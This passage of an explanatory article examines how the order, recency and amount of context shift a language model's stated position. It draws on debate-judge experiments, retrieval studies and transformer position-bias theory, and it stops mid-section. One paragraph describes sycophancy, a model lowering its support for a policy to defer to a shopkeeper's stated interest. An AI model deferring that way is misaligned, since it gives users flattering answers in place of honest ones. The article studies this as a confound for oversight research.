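# How the order, recency and length of context change a language model's stated position

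## What is a context window, and what does it mean for a model to have a position?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. If someone asks a model which side of a question it takes, the answer depends partly on the other text given with the question, such as earlier messages, documents, and arguments for one side or the other. The answer can change when that text gets longer or shorter, and sometimes when the same paragraphs are reordered. People now give models long documents and disputes and ask for a verdict, so it matters how much the verdict depends on the way the text is arranged.

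### Tokens, weights and the context window

The small pieces are called tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and a long word is split into several. According to Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens*, a token in its Gemini models averages about four characters, so 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words.

Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities and appends it, and the model then repeats the calculation on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

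p(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ | context) = p(t₁ | context) × p(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | context, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each token the model writes therefore helps to determine the tokens after it.

The calculation uses the model's weights and the context. The weights are a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. In ordinary use, they are the same for every user and do not change during a conversation. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls the knowledge they hold "parametric memory". A model can usually name the capital of France from its weights alone, but it can use the contents of a letter that arrived this morning only if someone pastes the letter into the context.

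The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* counts input tokens, output tokens, and any reasoning tokens the model produces before answering toward this limit. People often use "context window" for the text as well as the limit. Here, "the context" means the text currently in the window.

A chat with a model is a series of separate requests, each of which OpenAI describes as "independent and stateless". For the model to take account of the user's earlier messages, the application has to send them again, together with the model's own replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default and adds that developers can write the model's earlier replies themselves.

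Both companies now offer ways to store a conversation on their servers, and some assistants keep notes about a user from one week to the next. This stored text can affect an answer only after it is put back into the context. When a developer chains requests together on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens again. Anthropic explains that the application inserts the notes ahead of the user's first message in the next conversation.

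This makes it easier to test the effects of order on models than on people, who remember the arguments from the first reading. A researcher can send a model two arguments, record its answer, and then send the same arguments in reverse order without the first run affecting the second.

Context windows have become very large. The autumn 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for all four of the company's current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input; a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had 128,000 in total. The number of words per token varies because developers change how they split text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* equates a million tokens with roughly 555,000 words under the company's current scheme and about 750,000 under the older one. Even 555,000 words is enough for about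 5,500 paragraphs of a hundred words each.

A model does not necessarily make good use of all the text that fits in its window. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, a problem known as "context rot". Long-running work can fill even a million-token window, and many applications then use compaction, which replaces the older history with a shorter summary.

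### A position as a distribution over answers

Suppose someone asks a model whether a city should ban cars from its centre. The context contains two paragraphs before the question. One argues that the ban would make the air cleaner and the streets safer, and give people on foot more room. The other argues against the ban, saying that shops depend on deliveries, some residents cannot walk far, and traffic would move to the next district. Either paragraph can come first.

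The model's stated position is the answer it gives when asked which side it takes, measured as a choice (yes or no) or as a rating (say, from 0 for complete opposition to 100 for complete support). A single answer is weak evidence of it. Since software draws tokens from probabilities, the same request can produce a "yes" on one run and a "no" on the next. It is safer to treat the position as the whole distribution over possible answers, written

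p(y | question, context)

where y is an answer. A researcher can estimate it by sending the same request many times and counting. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the distribution also averages over all the lines of reasoning it might have produced.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, use this notation to define a belief shift, the difference between a model's answer before and after text has entered its context:

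p(y | question, empty context) → p(y | question, context)

An "empty" context may still contain instructions, because many applications insert their own before the user types anything. In practice, the empty condition is the one without the added material, and the two conditions must otherwise be the same.

The definition compares distributions rather than single answers because a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model supports the car ban in 60 out of 100 runs with no paragraphs in front of it, and in 75 out of 100 after reading the paragraph in favour. The shift is 15 percentage points. If the paragraph had no effect, the figure would be 60 both times, but a randomly chosen run from before and one from after would still disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A count of changed answers can therefore be high even when the position has not moved. To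 interpret such a count, a researcher has to know how often the model changes its answer when asked twice with nothing added.

Ratings have a related trap. Geng and colleagues score a change in rating by its direction relative to the starting point:

s × (rating after − rating before), where s = +1 if the first rating is below 50 and −1 if it is above 50

A model that starts at 70 and ends at 55 scores +15, because it has moved towards the other side. One that goes from 70 to 80 scores −10. The measure is sensible when ratings are steady, but less so for a model with no real leaning, whose ratings scatter around 50. If its first rating happens to be 60, the second will be lower on average, and if the first is 40, higher. Both changes count as positive movement, even though nothing has persuaded the model.

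None of this depends on whether a language model has beliefs as people do. Geng and colleagues use the word "belief" but measure only what they can observe from outside, and they note that a model's answers may not match what goes on inside it. They measure behaviour separately, by giving the model a task in which its choice of action implies a stance. For example, a model that endorses the car ban might still book a parking space in the centre when planning someone's day out.

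### What the text says, where it stands and how much there is

Added text can move a stated position in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart from the start.

The content, order and amount of text in the context may each affect a model's stated position. Replacing a paragraph against a ban with a better-argued one may reduce the model's support for the ban. The same paragraph may have more or less influence if it comes first rather than second. Ten paragraphs against the ban may outweigh one in favour, and a long zoning report that takes no view on the ban may still affect how well the model uses the arguments around it. Geng and colleagues tested content by having one model try to persuade another with techniques that ranged from factual information to appeals to empathy. They tested amount by having models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens on a topic. Answers changed in both kinds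 of test.

In practice, the content, length and placement of text in the context are hard to vary separately. A longer text usually contains more information than a short one, and anything inserted just before the question pushes earlier material further from the answer. Reordering is the cleanest manipulation available because it changes only the placement and keeps the words and length the same.

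An order effect is a change in the answer caused only by rearranging the same material. For the car ban, it is the difference

p(yes | question, for then against) − p(yes | question, against then for)

If the difference is positive, the paragraph in favour had more influence when it came first. This is primacy, the greater influence of material placed early in the context. If the difference is negative, the paragraph had more influence when it came second. This is recency, the greater influence of material placed late in the context, nearest the answer. Recency here refers to place in the context, not publication date, so a 2019 newspaper article just before the question benefits from it even if an article from this morning is at the top. Both effects are forms of position bias, which is any systematic dependence on where material is placed rather than on its content.

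The table gives invented results for three models, as the number of "yes" answers in 100 runs.

| Context before the question | Model with primacy | Model with recency | Model with no order effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither paragraph | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| For, then against | 66 | 54 | 70 |
| Against, then for | 54 | 66 | 70 |

The model in the last column shows the largest belief shift of the three and no order effect, as one would expect if it rated the case for the ban as stronger. Someone who tried only the order "for, then against" would see support rise in all three columns and could not tell which kind of model they were testing.

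In inputs longer than two paragraphs, primacy and recency can occur together. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* describes a tendency to overweight the beginning and end of a document and neglect the middle. Whether an order effect is a mistake depends on whether the material is exchangeable, meaning that it supports the same conclusion in any order.

### Order effects in people, and a neighbouring effect

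People show order effects too. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) gave volunteers lists of a person's traits, ordered from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse, and found that the earlier traits influenced their impressions more. Later attempts to replicate his findings have had mixed results, and one study listed in FORRT's replication record, *Forming impressions of personality*, found only a small primacy effect.

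Models do not necessarily inherit the human pattern. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) adapted the trait lists for three commercial models, using 200 pairs of job candidates whose descriptions contained the same six adjectives in different orders. Asked to choose between the two candidates, GPT-4o picked the one with the good traits first in 65.5% of cases and the one with the bad traits first in 31%, which suggests primacy. Asked to rate each candidate separately from 1 to 5, it usually gave equal marks. Where the marks differed, the results suggested recency, with the candidate whose bad traits came first scoring higher in 23% of pairs and the other candidate in 9.5%. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no order effect in the first format and a strong lean towards recency in the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to choose in the first, replying that the candidates had the same characteristics,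 and leaned mildly towards recency in the second. These models are several generations old, and a five-point scale will hide small differences. Still, the direction of the effect changed with the question format, on the same day and with the same adjectives, so we should not expect it to be the same everywhere.

Order effects are also easy to confuse with deference to the user, which researchers often call sycophancy. Suppose the person asking about the car ban adds, "I own a shop in the centre and I think this would ruin me," and the model's support for the ban drops. The model has responded to what the new sentence says, particularly whose opinion it reports, and not to a change in order. Moving the sentence helps to tell the two effects apart. If the answer leans towards the shopkeeper by the same amount whether the remark comes first or last in the context, the model is showing deference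 without an order effect. If it leans that way only when the remark comes last, recency explains at least part of the shift.

In ordinary conversation, the user's newest message is nearly always closest to the model's answer, so the effect of what it says is mixed with the effect of where it appears. The same is true in experiments where one party argues with a model over many rounds. Comparing the model's answers before and after the argument shows how far its position moved, but cannot by itself show whether it moved because of the arguments, because someone kept insisting, or because the insistence came last in the context.

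## Does the same material in a different order produce a different answer?

Changing the order of the same material often changes a model's answer. In one experiment, a small model changed its verdict on about two thirds of the debates it read when the two sides swapped places. In some experiments models favour the material that comes first, and in others the material that comes last. At least one larger model showed no reliable order effect on debates where order strongly affected the smaller models.

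Much of the evidence comes from research on AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which is right. A researcher can then rearrange the transcript and send it to the judge again.

### Debate transcripts in both orders

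In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 factual questions about science and technology. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that the idea was not viable.

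Each side wrote three arguments of up to 100 words, one per round, and saw only what its opponent had written in earlier rounds. Since neither side was answering the other within a round, the researchers could swap the two arguments in every round and still have a transcript that made sense. If T is an argument for the true statement and F an argument for the false one, the judge read either

T F T F T F or F T F T F T

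The swap moves each argument by only one place, or about a hundred words. It also changes which side comes first and which comes last.

Three of the judges were small models with downloadable weights: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The last number in each name is roughly how many billion weights the model has. The researchers also added a general belief about the topic to the judges' instructions. This belief was true in some runs (supersonic aircraft exist) and false in others (nobody has built a reliable one).

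The table shows how often the judges with a correct belief picked the true statement. A coin flip would score 50%.

| Judge | Before the debate | Correct side first | Correct side second | Average of both orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% | 74.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% | 62.0% |

Debate makes Gemma a much better judge in the first order, but the same arguments in the other order leave it far less accurate than random guessing, so testing only the first order would be misleading. The average of 62% suggests that debate makes Gemma somewhat less accurate, but it describes neither result well because the two are 65.5 percentage points apart.

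Gemma judged the debates in both orders, so we can work out roughly how many of its verdicts depended on the order. Every debate belongs to one of four groups. Gemma is right in both orders (a), wrong in both (w), sides with whoever comes first (f), or sides with whoever comes second (s). As percentages of all debates:

a + f = 94.8

a + s = 29.3

f − s = 65.5

The four groups add up to 100, so w + s = 5.2. This puts f between 65.5 and 70.7, and a between 24.1 and 29.3. Gemma therefore sided with whichever argument came first in about two thirds of the debates, and chose the right answer in both orders in fewer than a third. Some verdicts would change between runs by chance, but chance would add to f and s about equally, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

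These models are sensitive to order even when their instructions assign them no belief. In that condition, Llama scored 83.3% when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma scored 67.7% and 27.3%. Both had answered more than 70% of the questions correctly before reading any debate, so reading one with the correct side second took them from mostly right to mostly wrong.

Order had less effect when the belief was false. With the correct side first, Llama rose from 25.2% to 45.8% and Gemma from 11.3% to 25.0%. With the correct side second, the study's averages imply scores of about 19% for Llama and 10% for Gemma. Qwen started at 44.7% and fell in both orders, to 21.9% with the correct side first and 5.1% with it second. Order still affected Qwen's score, but something else in the debate or the instructions pulled it towards the false statement in both orders.

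The prompt numbers the two statements and asks the judge to reply with "Statement 1" or "Statement 2". If the numbers followed the speaking order, a tendency to answer "Statement 1" would produce the same pattern as a preference for the first argument. Both would be position biases, but they would need different remedies.

### Larger judges

Carro and colleagues also used five commercial models as judges, but they report results by order for only one, Claude Sonnet 4. With a correct belief, it scored 90.9% when the correct side came first and 96.0% when it came second. With a false belief, it scored 7.1% and 9.1%. Both differences slightly favoured the second side, but neither was statistically significant. A sample of about a hundred debates in each order could easily miss a real gap of a few points, but not one as large as Gemma's.

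For the other four we have only averages over the two orders. Those averages still put a limit on how large the order effect can have been. If a judge is right 90% of the time overall, the most lopsided possibility is 100% in one order and 80% in the other. In general,

largest possible gap = 2 × (100 − average), for an average of at least 50%

The table applies this to the runs with no assigned belief.

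| Judge | Average after the debate | Largest possible gap between orders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4% | 19 points |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 30 points |

Llama and Gemma had gaps of about 40 points under the same conditions, so the commercial models were less sensitive to order on these questions. But the commercial models may not weigh arguments more evenly, because they had answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly before the debate began, and order has little effect on a judge that already knows the answer. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a false belief, its average fell to 26.8%, which is compatible with a gap of anything up to 54 points. We can therefore learn little from these figures about judges that don't know the answer, which is the case that matters most for debate.

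The two groups may also differ in more than size. The judges' prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, but the researchers measured the small models' agreement with the assigned belief by comparing the probabilities of the two statements in a single calculation. If the verdicts in the table came from the same calculation, the small judges answered without first writing out any reasoning, which could explain part of their primacy.

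### Debates that favour the second speaker

An earlier experiment by many of the same researchers found the opposite tendency. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate one another on 145 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In the sequential version, the second debater read the first debater's argument before writing its own. Each pairing of models produced 290 verdicts. If position made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of them, and between roughly 128 and 162 in 95% of cases. The second debater won far more often than that in every pairing except OpenAI's o3 against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

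The difference between this result and Gemma's is not simply recency against primacy, because the two experiments varied different things. In a sequential debate, the second speaker can rebut the first in every round, and nobody can rebut the second speaker's final turn, so the second speaker may win because it has better material. The researchers could not test this by swapping the order of the arguments, because a rebuttal makes little sense before the claim it rebuts. They could only change which model opened, which produces a new debate.

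The same study also ran simultaneous debates. The judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, 12 with each side first, and chose the same side in 84.5% of them on average. By the reasoning used above for the commercial judges, order can have changed how often this judge chose a given side by at most 31 percentage points on a typical question (2 × 15.5). Carro and colleagues think the consistency reflects the judge's prior views, which seems likely for dilemmas such as whether a judge should take a bribe.

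So the second speaker's advantage is weak evidence of recency in the sense used here, though it is good evidence about sequential debate as a procedure. The 2026 paper concludes that position bias depends on the format of the debate and the judge. One study used factual questions and the other mostly moral ones, and this difference could also contribute to the change in direction.

### Documents that disagree

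People use models to answer questions from search results more often than to judge formal debates. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search assistant finds several web pages, copies passages from them into the context, and asks the model for an answer. The pages often disagree, and the assistant has to put their passages in some order.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) reports a primacy effect, in which the first few documents in a group had a disproportionate influence on the answer. Naphade built a dataset of 1,635 yes-or-no questions on which sources conflict, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 passages from the web. A typical question comes with about nine passages of just under 400 words each, split almost evenly between yes and no.

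The models in the study included Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which are much larger than the small debate judges, so primacy is probably not peculiar to very small models. Primacy also matters in practice because a search engine normally puts the page it ranks highest at the top, and a model that gives extra weight to the top of the list will amplify that ranking. A page that ranks highly because it matches the wording of the question then gains influence over the answer without containing any better evidence.

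Asking a model which document persuaded it is a less reliable way to catch an order effect than moving the documents and asking again. Naphade tested something close to the first method on 200 questions, asking Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removing each document in turn to find out which one did. The model was right on 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% for guessing among the nine documents.

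### What seems to decide the direction

The effect of order clearly depends on the model. When Gemma and Claude Sonnet 4 judged debates from the same set, one sided with the opening side most of the time and the other showed no reliable lean. The form of the question can matter as much. In Hämäläinen's experiment, GPT-4o's order effect reversed between choosing and rating.

The direction of the bias may also depend on the quality of the options. In *Fragile Preferences* (2025), Yin, Vardi and Choudhary reported that models leaned towards the first option when all the options were good and towards later ones when they were poor. If so, an employer who tests a hiring assistant on strong applicants and corrects for its preference for the first option could make the bias worse when the applicants are weak. Two sound experiments on the same model could also find opposite biases if one used good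 options and the other used poor ones.

The question itself can also come before or after the evidence. A model can relate each document to the question while processing that document only if the question comes first, because a transformer cannot go back and reprocess earlier text in light of later text, as the next section explains. *Query Timing* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, 2026) examined this issue and reported order biases that ran opposite to people's and were stronger in newer models.

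Claude Sonnet 4's steadiness supports the idea that order effects are a weakness of small models that will disappear in better ones, but *Query Timing* is evidence against it. The tasks were different, so the results could both be right, but we should not assume that a newer model is free of order effects. The debate experiments cannot settle the role of timing, because their prompt states the two competing claims before the transcript and asks for the verdict after it.

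Reasoning before answering might reduce the effect of order, because a model that writes out the case for each side has to return to material it would otherwise neglect. Naphade compared answers with and without written reasoning and found that the average probability of a "yes" changed by less than half a percentage point. This doesn't show that reasoning has no effect, because the average change would be zero if reasoning raised the probability by 20 points on half of the questions and lowered it by 20 on the rest. The comparison also doesn't measure whether reasoning shrinks the gap between two orders. Testing that would require running both orders with and without reasoning.

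### People judging debates

People judging AI debates also seem to lean towards the first speaker, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and pick the culprit. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The sides took turns, speaking three times each, and participants had to read the speeches in order. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict.

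Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. To compare this with the models, it helps to convert each pair of scores into the share of verdicts that went to the first speaker:

share for the first side = ½ × [accuracy with correct side first + (100 − accuracy with correct side second)]

A judge with no lean would score 50%.

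| Judge | Correct side first | Correct side second | Share for the first side |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4B, correct belief | 94.8% | 29.3% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-4B, no assigned belief | 67.7% | 27.3% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no assigned belief | 83.3% | 42.4% | 70% |
| People in Liu and colleagues | 63% | 41% | about 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, correct belief | 90.9% | 96.0% | 47% |

On these numbers, people lean towards the first speaker, but less than the small models do. But the human figures don't come from the same material in two orders. The study used four stories, and the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of them (63%) and second in the other two (41%). Liu and colleagues arranged the stories this way so that neither side would have an overall advantage, and they had no hypothesis about the effect of speaking order. If the culprit happened to be easier to identify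 in the first pair of stories, readers unaffected by order would show the same gap.

The reported significance level (p < .001) does not remove this worry, because it was calculated with participants as the sample, but the speaking order varied only between stories. There are six ways to choose which two of the four stories have the culprit's accuser speak first. Even if order had no effect, the two easiest stories would be chosen by chance one time in six.

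The study's second result on speaking order has the same weakness. The study mainly tested rhetorical tricks, such as adding jargon or padding to one side's speeches. Participants chose the side using the trick 67% of the time when that side spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. The tricks appeared on both sides of every story, so the test of the tricks themselves was fair, but the speaking order within each story never changed.

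A proper comparison would give people and models the same transcripts in both orders. Carro and colleagues came close by having people judge debates from the same dataset. The readers' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but the paper does not report their verdicts by which side came first. With only 92 people in that condition, this breakdown would be imprecise, but it should be enough to detect a lean as strong as Gemma's.

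## Why does a transformer weigh text by its position?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes text through a stack of layers. This design gives early text more routes to the answer and the most recent text a more direct route. Which effect matters more depends on the number of layers, how the model encodes position and what it learned in training. Researchers can now predict fairly well how much the tokens at each position influence the next token, but not yet which side of an argument will benefit.

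### Attention as a weighted average

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer updates all the vectors. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. For each token i, the layer scores every token j that i may draw on, according to how well their vectors match. It then converts the scores s into weights that add up to 1:

weight of j for i = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

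The layer averages the contents of those tokens using these weights. A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much weight, so a good match can dominate the average.

Under causal masking, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The model computes the next token from the vector of the last token in the context, so an earlier paragraph can affect the answer only by changing that vector.

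Nothing described so far favours the start or the end of the context. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so with a single layer the last token would give a paragraph the same weight wherever the paragraph stood. Position starts to matter in the second layer, because that layer averages vectors that are already mixtures. In the car-ban example, the second paragraph's vectors already contain some information from the first paragraph, but information can never pass from the second paragraph to the first.

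### Four tokens and two layers

In a context of four tokens where every token spreads its attention evenly, token 1 can draw only on itself. Token 2 takes half from itself and half from token 1, and token 3 takes a third from each of the first three. Token 4 takes a quarter from each of the four, so all four have equal influence on it after one layer.

In the second layer, token 4 again takes a quarter from each position, but token 1 is now part of every vector it draws on, while token 4 is part of only one:

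token 1: ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.52

token 2: ¼ × (½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.27

token 3: ¼ × (⅓ + ¼) = 0.15

token 4: ¼ × ¼ = 0.06

This is primacy, and it arises although no token prefers early text.

Real transformers add the average to a token's old vector instead of replacing the vector with it. This shortcut around the attention step is a residual connection. Suppose that half of each new vector is the token's own old content and half is the average. Then a quarter of token 4's final vector has skipped both attention steps, half has gone through one of them, and a quarter has gone through both. The first portion is entirely token 4's own content, the second comes equally from all four tokens, and the third divides as above:

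token 1: ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.52 = 0.26

token 2: ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.27 = 0.19

token 3: ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.15 = 0.16

token 4: ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.06 = 0.39

Influence is now high at both ends. The calculation illustrates the mechanism and is not a measurement of any model. Trained models do not spread their attention evenly, and the share of one half is arbitrary. Changing that share and the number of layers changes the shape a good deal:

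| Layers | Own content kept in each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | none | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

Residual connections boost only token 4, and token 3 has less influence than token 2 in every row. In a real request, the last token usually belongs to the question or the formatting around it. So with even attention, residual connections don't boost a paragraph just before the question. If such a paragraph has an advantage, something else must contribute to it.

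### Encodings that favour nearby tokens

One possible reason is the way models keep track of word order. Many designs build the distance between two tokens into their attention score. ALiBi subtracts a fixed penalty from the score for every token of distance. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Llama and Qwen models use, rotates each token's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, which can also lower the scores of distant tokens.

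Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out how such a penalty combines with causal masking. The four-token example shows the idea. Suppose that each extra token of distance halves the weight, and leave out residual connections. After one layer, the influences on token 4 are 0.07, 0.13, 0.27 and 0.53, which is strong recency. After two layers they are 0.18, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.28, and the peak has moved back to token 3. In general, the peak lies at a distance of roughly

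t / (eᵐ − 1)

tokens from the end, where t is the number of layers. A steeper penalty brings the peak closer to the answer, and more layers push it back towards the beginning. With 32 layers and a penalty of 0.01, the formula puts the peak about 3,200 tokens back, so in any shorter context influence would be highest at the start.

For RoPE, Wu and colleagues derived a similar trade-off with a much gentler decline over distance. They had to assume that the model relies on the slowest-rotating parts of the vectors, as earlier observations of language models suggest.

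The researchers also trained small attention-only networks to find the label of a matching item in a list of eight. The correct item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, so the training data did not favor any position. At test time, they put the same item at two positions with different labels and checked which label the network chose. Deeper networks favored the earlier position more strongly. RoPE and ALiBi's distance penalty both reduced this preference, but ALiBi reduced it more.

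### Predicted and measured influence

Wu and colleagues also proved that, without residual connections, adding layers eventually concentrates all influence on the first token. Trained models do not behave like this, and the researchers left the mismatch as an open problem.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, traced it to the missing residual connections. In their theory, causal masking moves influence towards the start, residual connections hold it near the end, and position encodings that favour nearby tokens add to the recency bias. They estimated how much of each layer's new vector comes from attention rather than from old content, since this varies between layers in a real model.

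They then tested the theory on ten models with between 3 billion and 176 billion weights, using several text collections, for 30 combinations in all. They measured a token's influence by calculating how much a small change in its vector changes the probability of the model's next token. The mismatch between prediction and measurement is the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured curve, as a share of the text's length. It was 0.62 for the theory without residual connections and 0.60 when every layer kept half of its old content. With the estimated shares, it fell by about 85%, to 0.09.

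The theory without residual connections puts nearly all influence on the first token, so the distance of 0.62 between its prediction and the measured influence is roughly the average position of the measured influence. In these models, that average was a little past the middle of the text, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that early tokens dominate.

Despite the good fit, architecture may not explain everything, because the layer shares come from trained models, as do the average attention patterns for models with RoPE. The theory explains how the layers combine, but not why training gave them those patterns. The evidence for the role of architecture is clearer in the ALiBi models, where Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores and still predicted the curve well.

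The even-attention matrices in the four-token example come from *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026), which analyses untrained models. A network with random weights has not learned to match one token with another, so it spreads its attention almost evenly. Chowdhury measured influence by position in untrained versions of GPT-2 and a 24-layer Qwen2 model and found the U-shape in both. In the Qwen2 model, the curve was nearly identical with and without RoPE. The U-shape therefore does not originate in training, though training can reshape it. The pretrained Qwen2 model had the same broad U, with new sharp spikes at the boundaries between documents.

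Chowdhury describes the U-shape as a certainty of the architecture. Huan and Yuan (2026) reached a more cautious result for a continuous version of the transformer in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. They found that causal masking can amplify early positions and residual connections can preserve an advantage at the end, but neither forces a U-shape by itself. Whether one appears depends on the weights, the data and the way the model produces its output. The ten-layer example with 50% kept supports this, since it has both causal masking and residual connections, yet the end has almost no influence.

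Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, moved a ten-word window across texts in four models and measured how much each position contributed to the prediction at each layer. Recency grew steadily with depth and primacy shrank, which seems to contradict the masking theory, in which primacy grows with depth. But the two are not directly comparable, because the study measured the importance of the vector at each position partway through the network, and by then that vector contains information from earlier tokens. At the final layer all the importance must be at the last position, because the model predicts the next token from that vector alone. So part of the growth in recency reflects information moving to the last position from elsewhere in the text. The study's other main finding supports the view that positional bias originates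 inside the model. The curves for natural texts and for the same kind of text with its words scrambled were almost identical, with correlations above 0.99.

### What training on retrieval adds

A model could also learn to favour both ends because doing so helps with its training tasks. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested this by training two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion weights from scratch on lists of 64 items. In one task the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, which makes every position equally useful. In another it had to repeat only the last one to seven items.

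Models trained on the first task recalled nearly everything but tended to begin with the first item. Models trained on the second showed recency, as expected. When trained on the combined tasks, the GPT-2 models developed a U-shaped accuracy curve. The Llama model still recalled almost the whole list but now started from both ends.

Recency here simply follows what the task rewards. Primacy is harder to explain, because the whole-list task gives the first item no special value. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other designs on it:

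| Design | How it reads the list | Result on the whole-list task |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only transformer (GPT-2, Llama) | Each token draws only on earlier ones | Usually starts from the first item |
| Recurrent network | One item at a time | Strong primacy |
| Encoder-decoder transformer (T5) | Every item can draw on every other | No primacy |

They conclude that primacy needs both a task that demands recall of the whole list and a design that reads in one direction. The comparison supports this, but it includes only one network of each alternative kind, and those networks differ in more than reading direction. The recurrent result also complicates the masking theory, because the recurrent network showed primacy without a stack of masked attention layers to multiply the routes from the first token. Multiplying routes is therefore probably not the only way to get primacy.

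In the transformers, part of the effect depended on attention sinks, which are early tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers where the first token acted as a sink, primacy disappeared and whole-list recall got worse, most clearly in the GPT-2 models. Recall of the last few items hardly changed, so primacy and recency seem to rely on partly separate mechanisms.

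The architectural and training accounts are compatible, because a model's design makes positional influence available and training determines how the model uses it. Wu and colleagues' small networks were biased by design towards early positions, but they produced a U-shaped accuracy curve only after training on data in which the answer was always at the start or the end. Chowdhury found that an untrained model can have a U-shaped influence curve, but such a model can still be unable to answer a question from any position.

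### Finding a fact by its order of mention

Position also affects how a model finds a fact, which is separate from how much weight the fact gets. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026), models read short lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Zhou recorded the vector at the end of the prompt for a question about Alice and for one about Bob, then averaged the difference between the two over many lists. This difference should carry over to lists about other people if the model finds Bob's fact as "the second fact", but not if it finds the fact by his name.

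The difference carried over to new lists of four facts. When Zhou added it to the model's calculation during questions about these lists, a Qwen model switched to the fact at the intended place in 84% of cases, a Gemma model in 54% and a Llama model in 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never did this. In sentences with two subjects, such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear," the model treated Carol's fact as the second, although hers is the third name. When Zhou used filler text to separate the effect of order from that of distance in tokens, order mattered more, clearly so in Qwen.

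The first fact's internal address is far from the others, and later addresses are close together, so Zhou could steer a model to the first fact most reliably and to those in the middle least reliably. This may help explain why models easily miss material in the middle even when attention is available for it. But a debate transcript is much less tidy than these lists. Zhou's questions also each have one stated answer, whereas a verdict on the car ban requires the model to combine many statements. Being easier to find does not necessarily make the first statement the most persuasive.

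### Is the bias a mathematical necessity?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that no model with causal masking can avoid primacy. Their theorem assumes that at least one token gives some weight to an earlier token, that no token gives weight to a later one, and that the model's output depends on both the content and the position of tokens.

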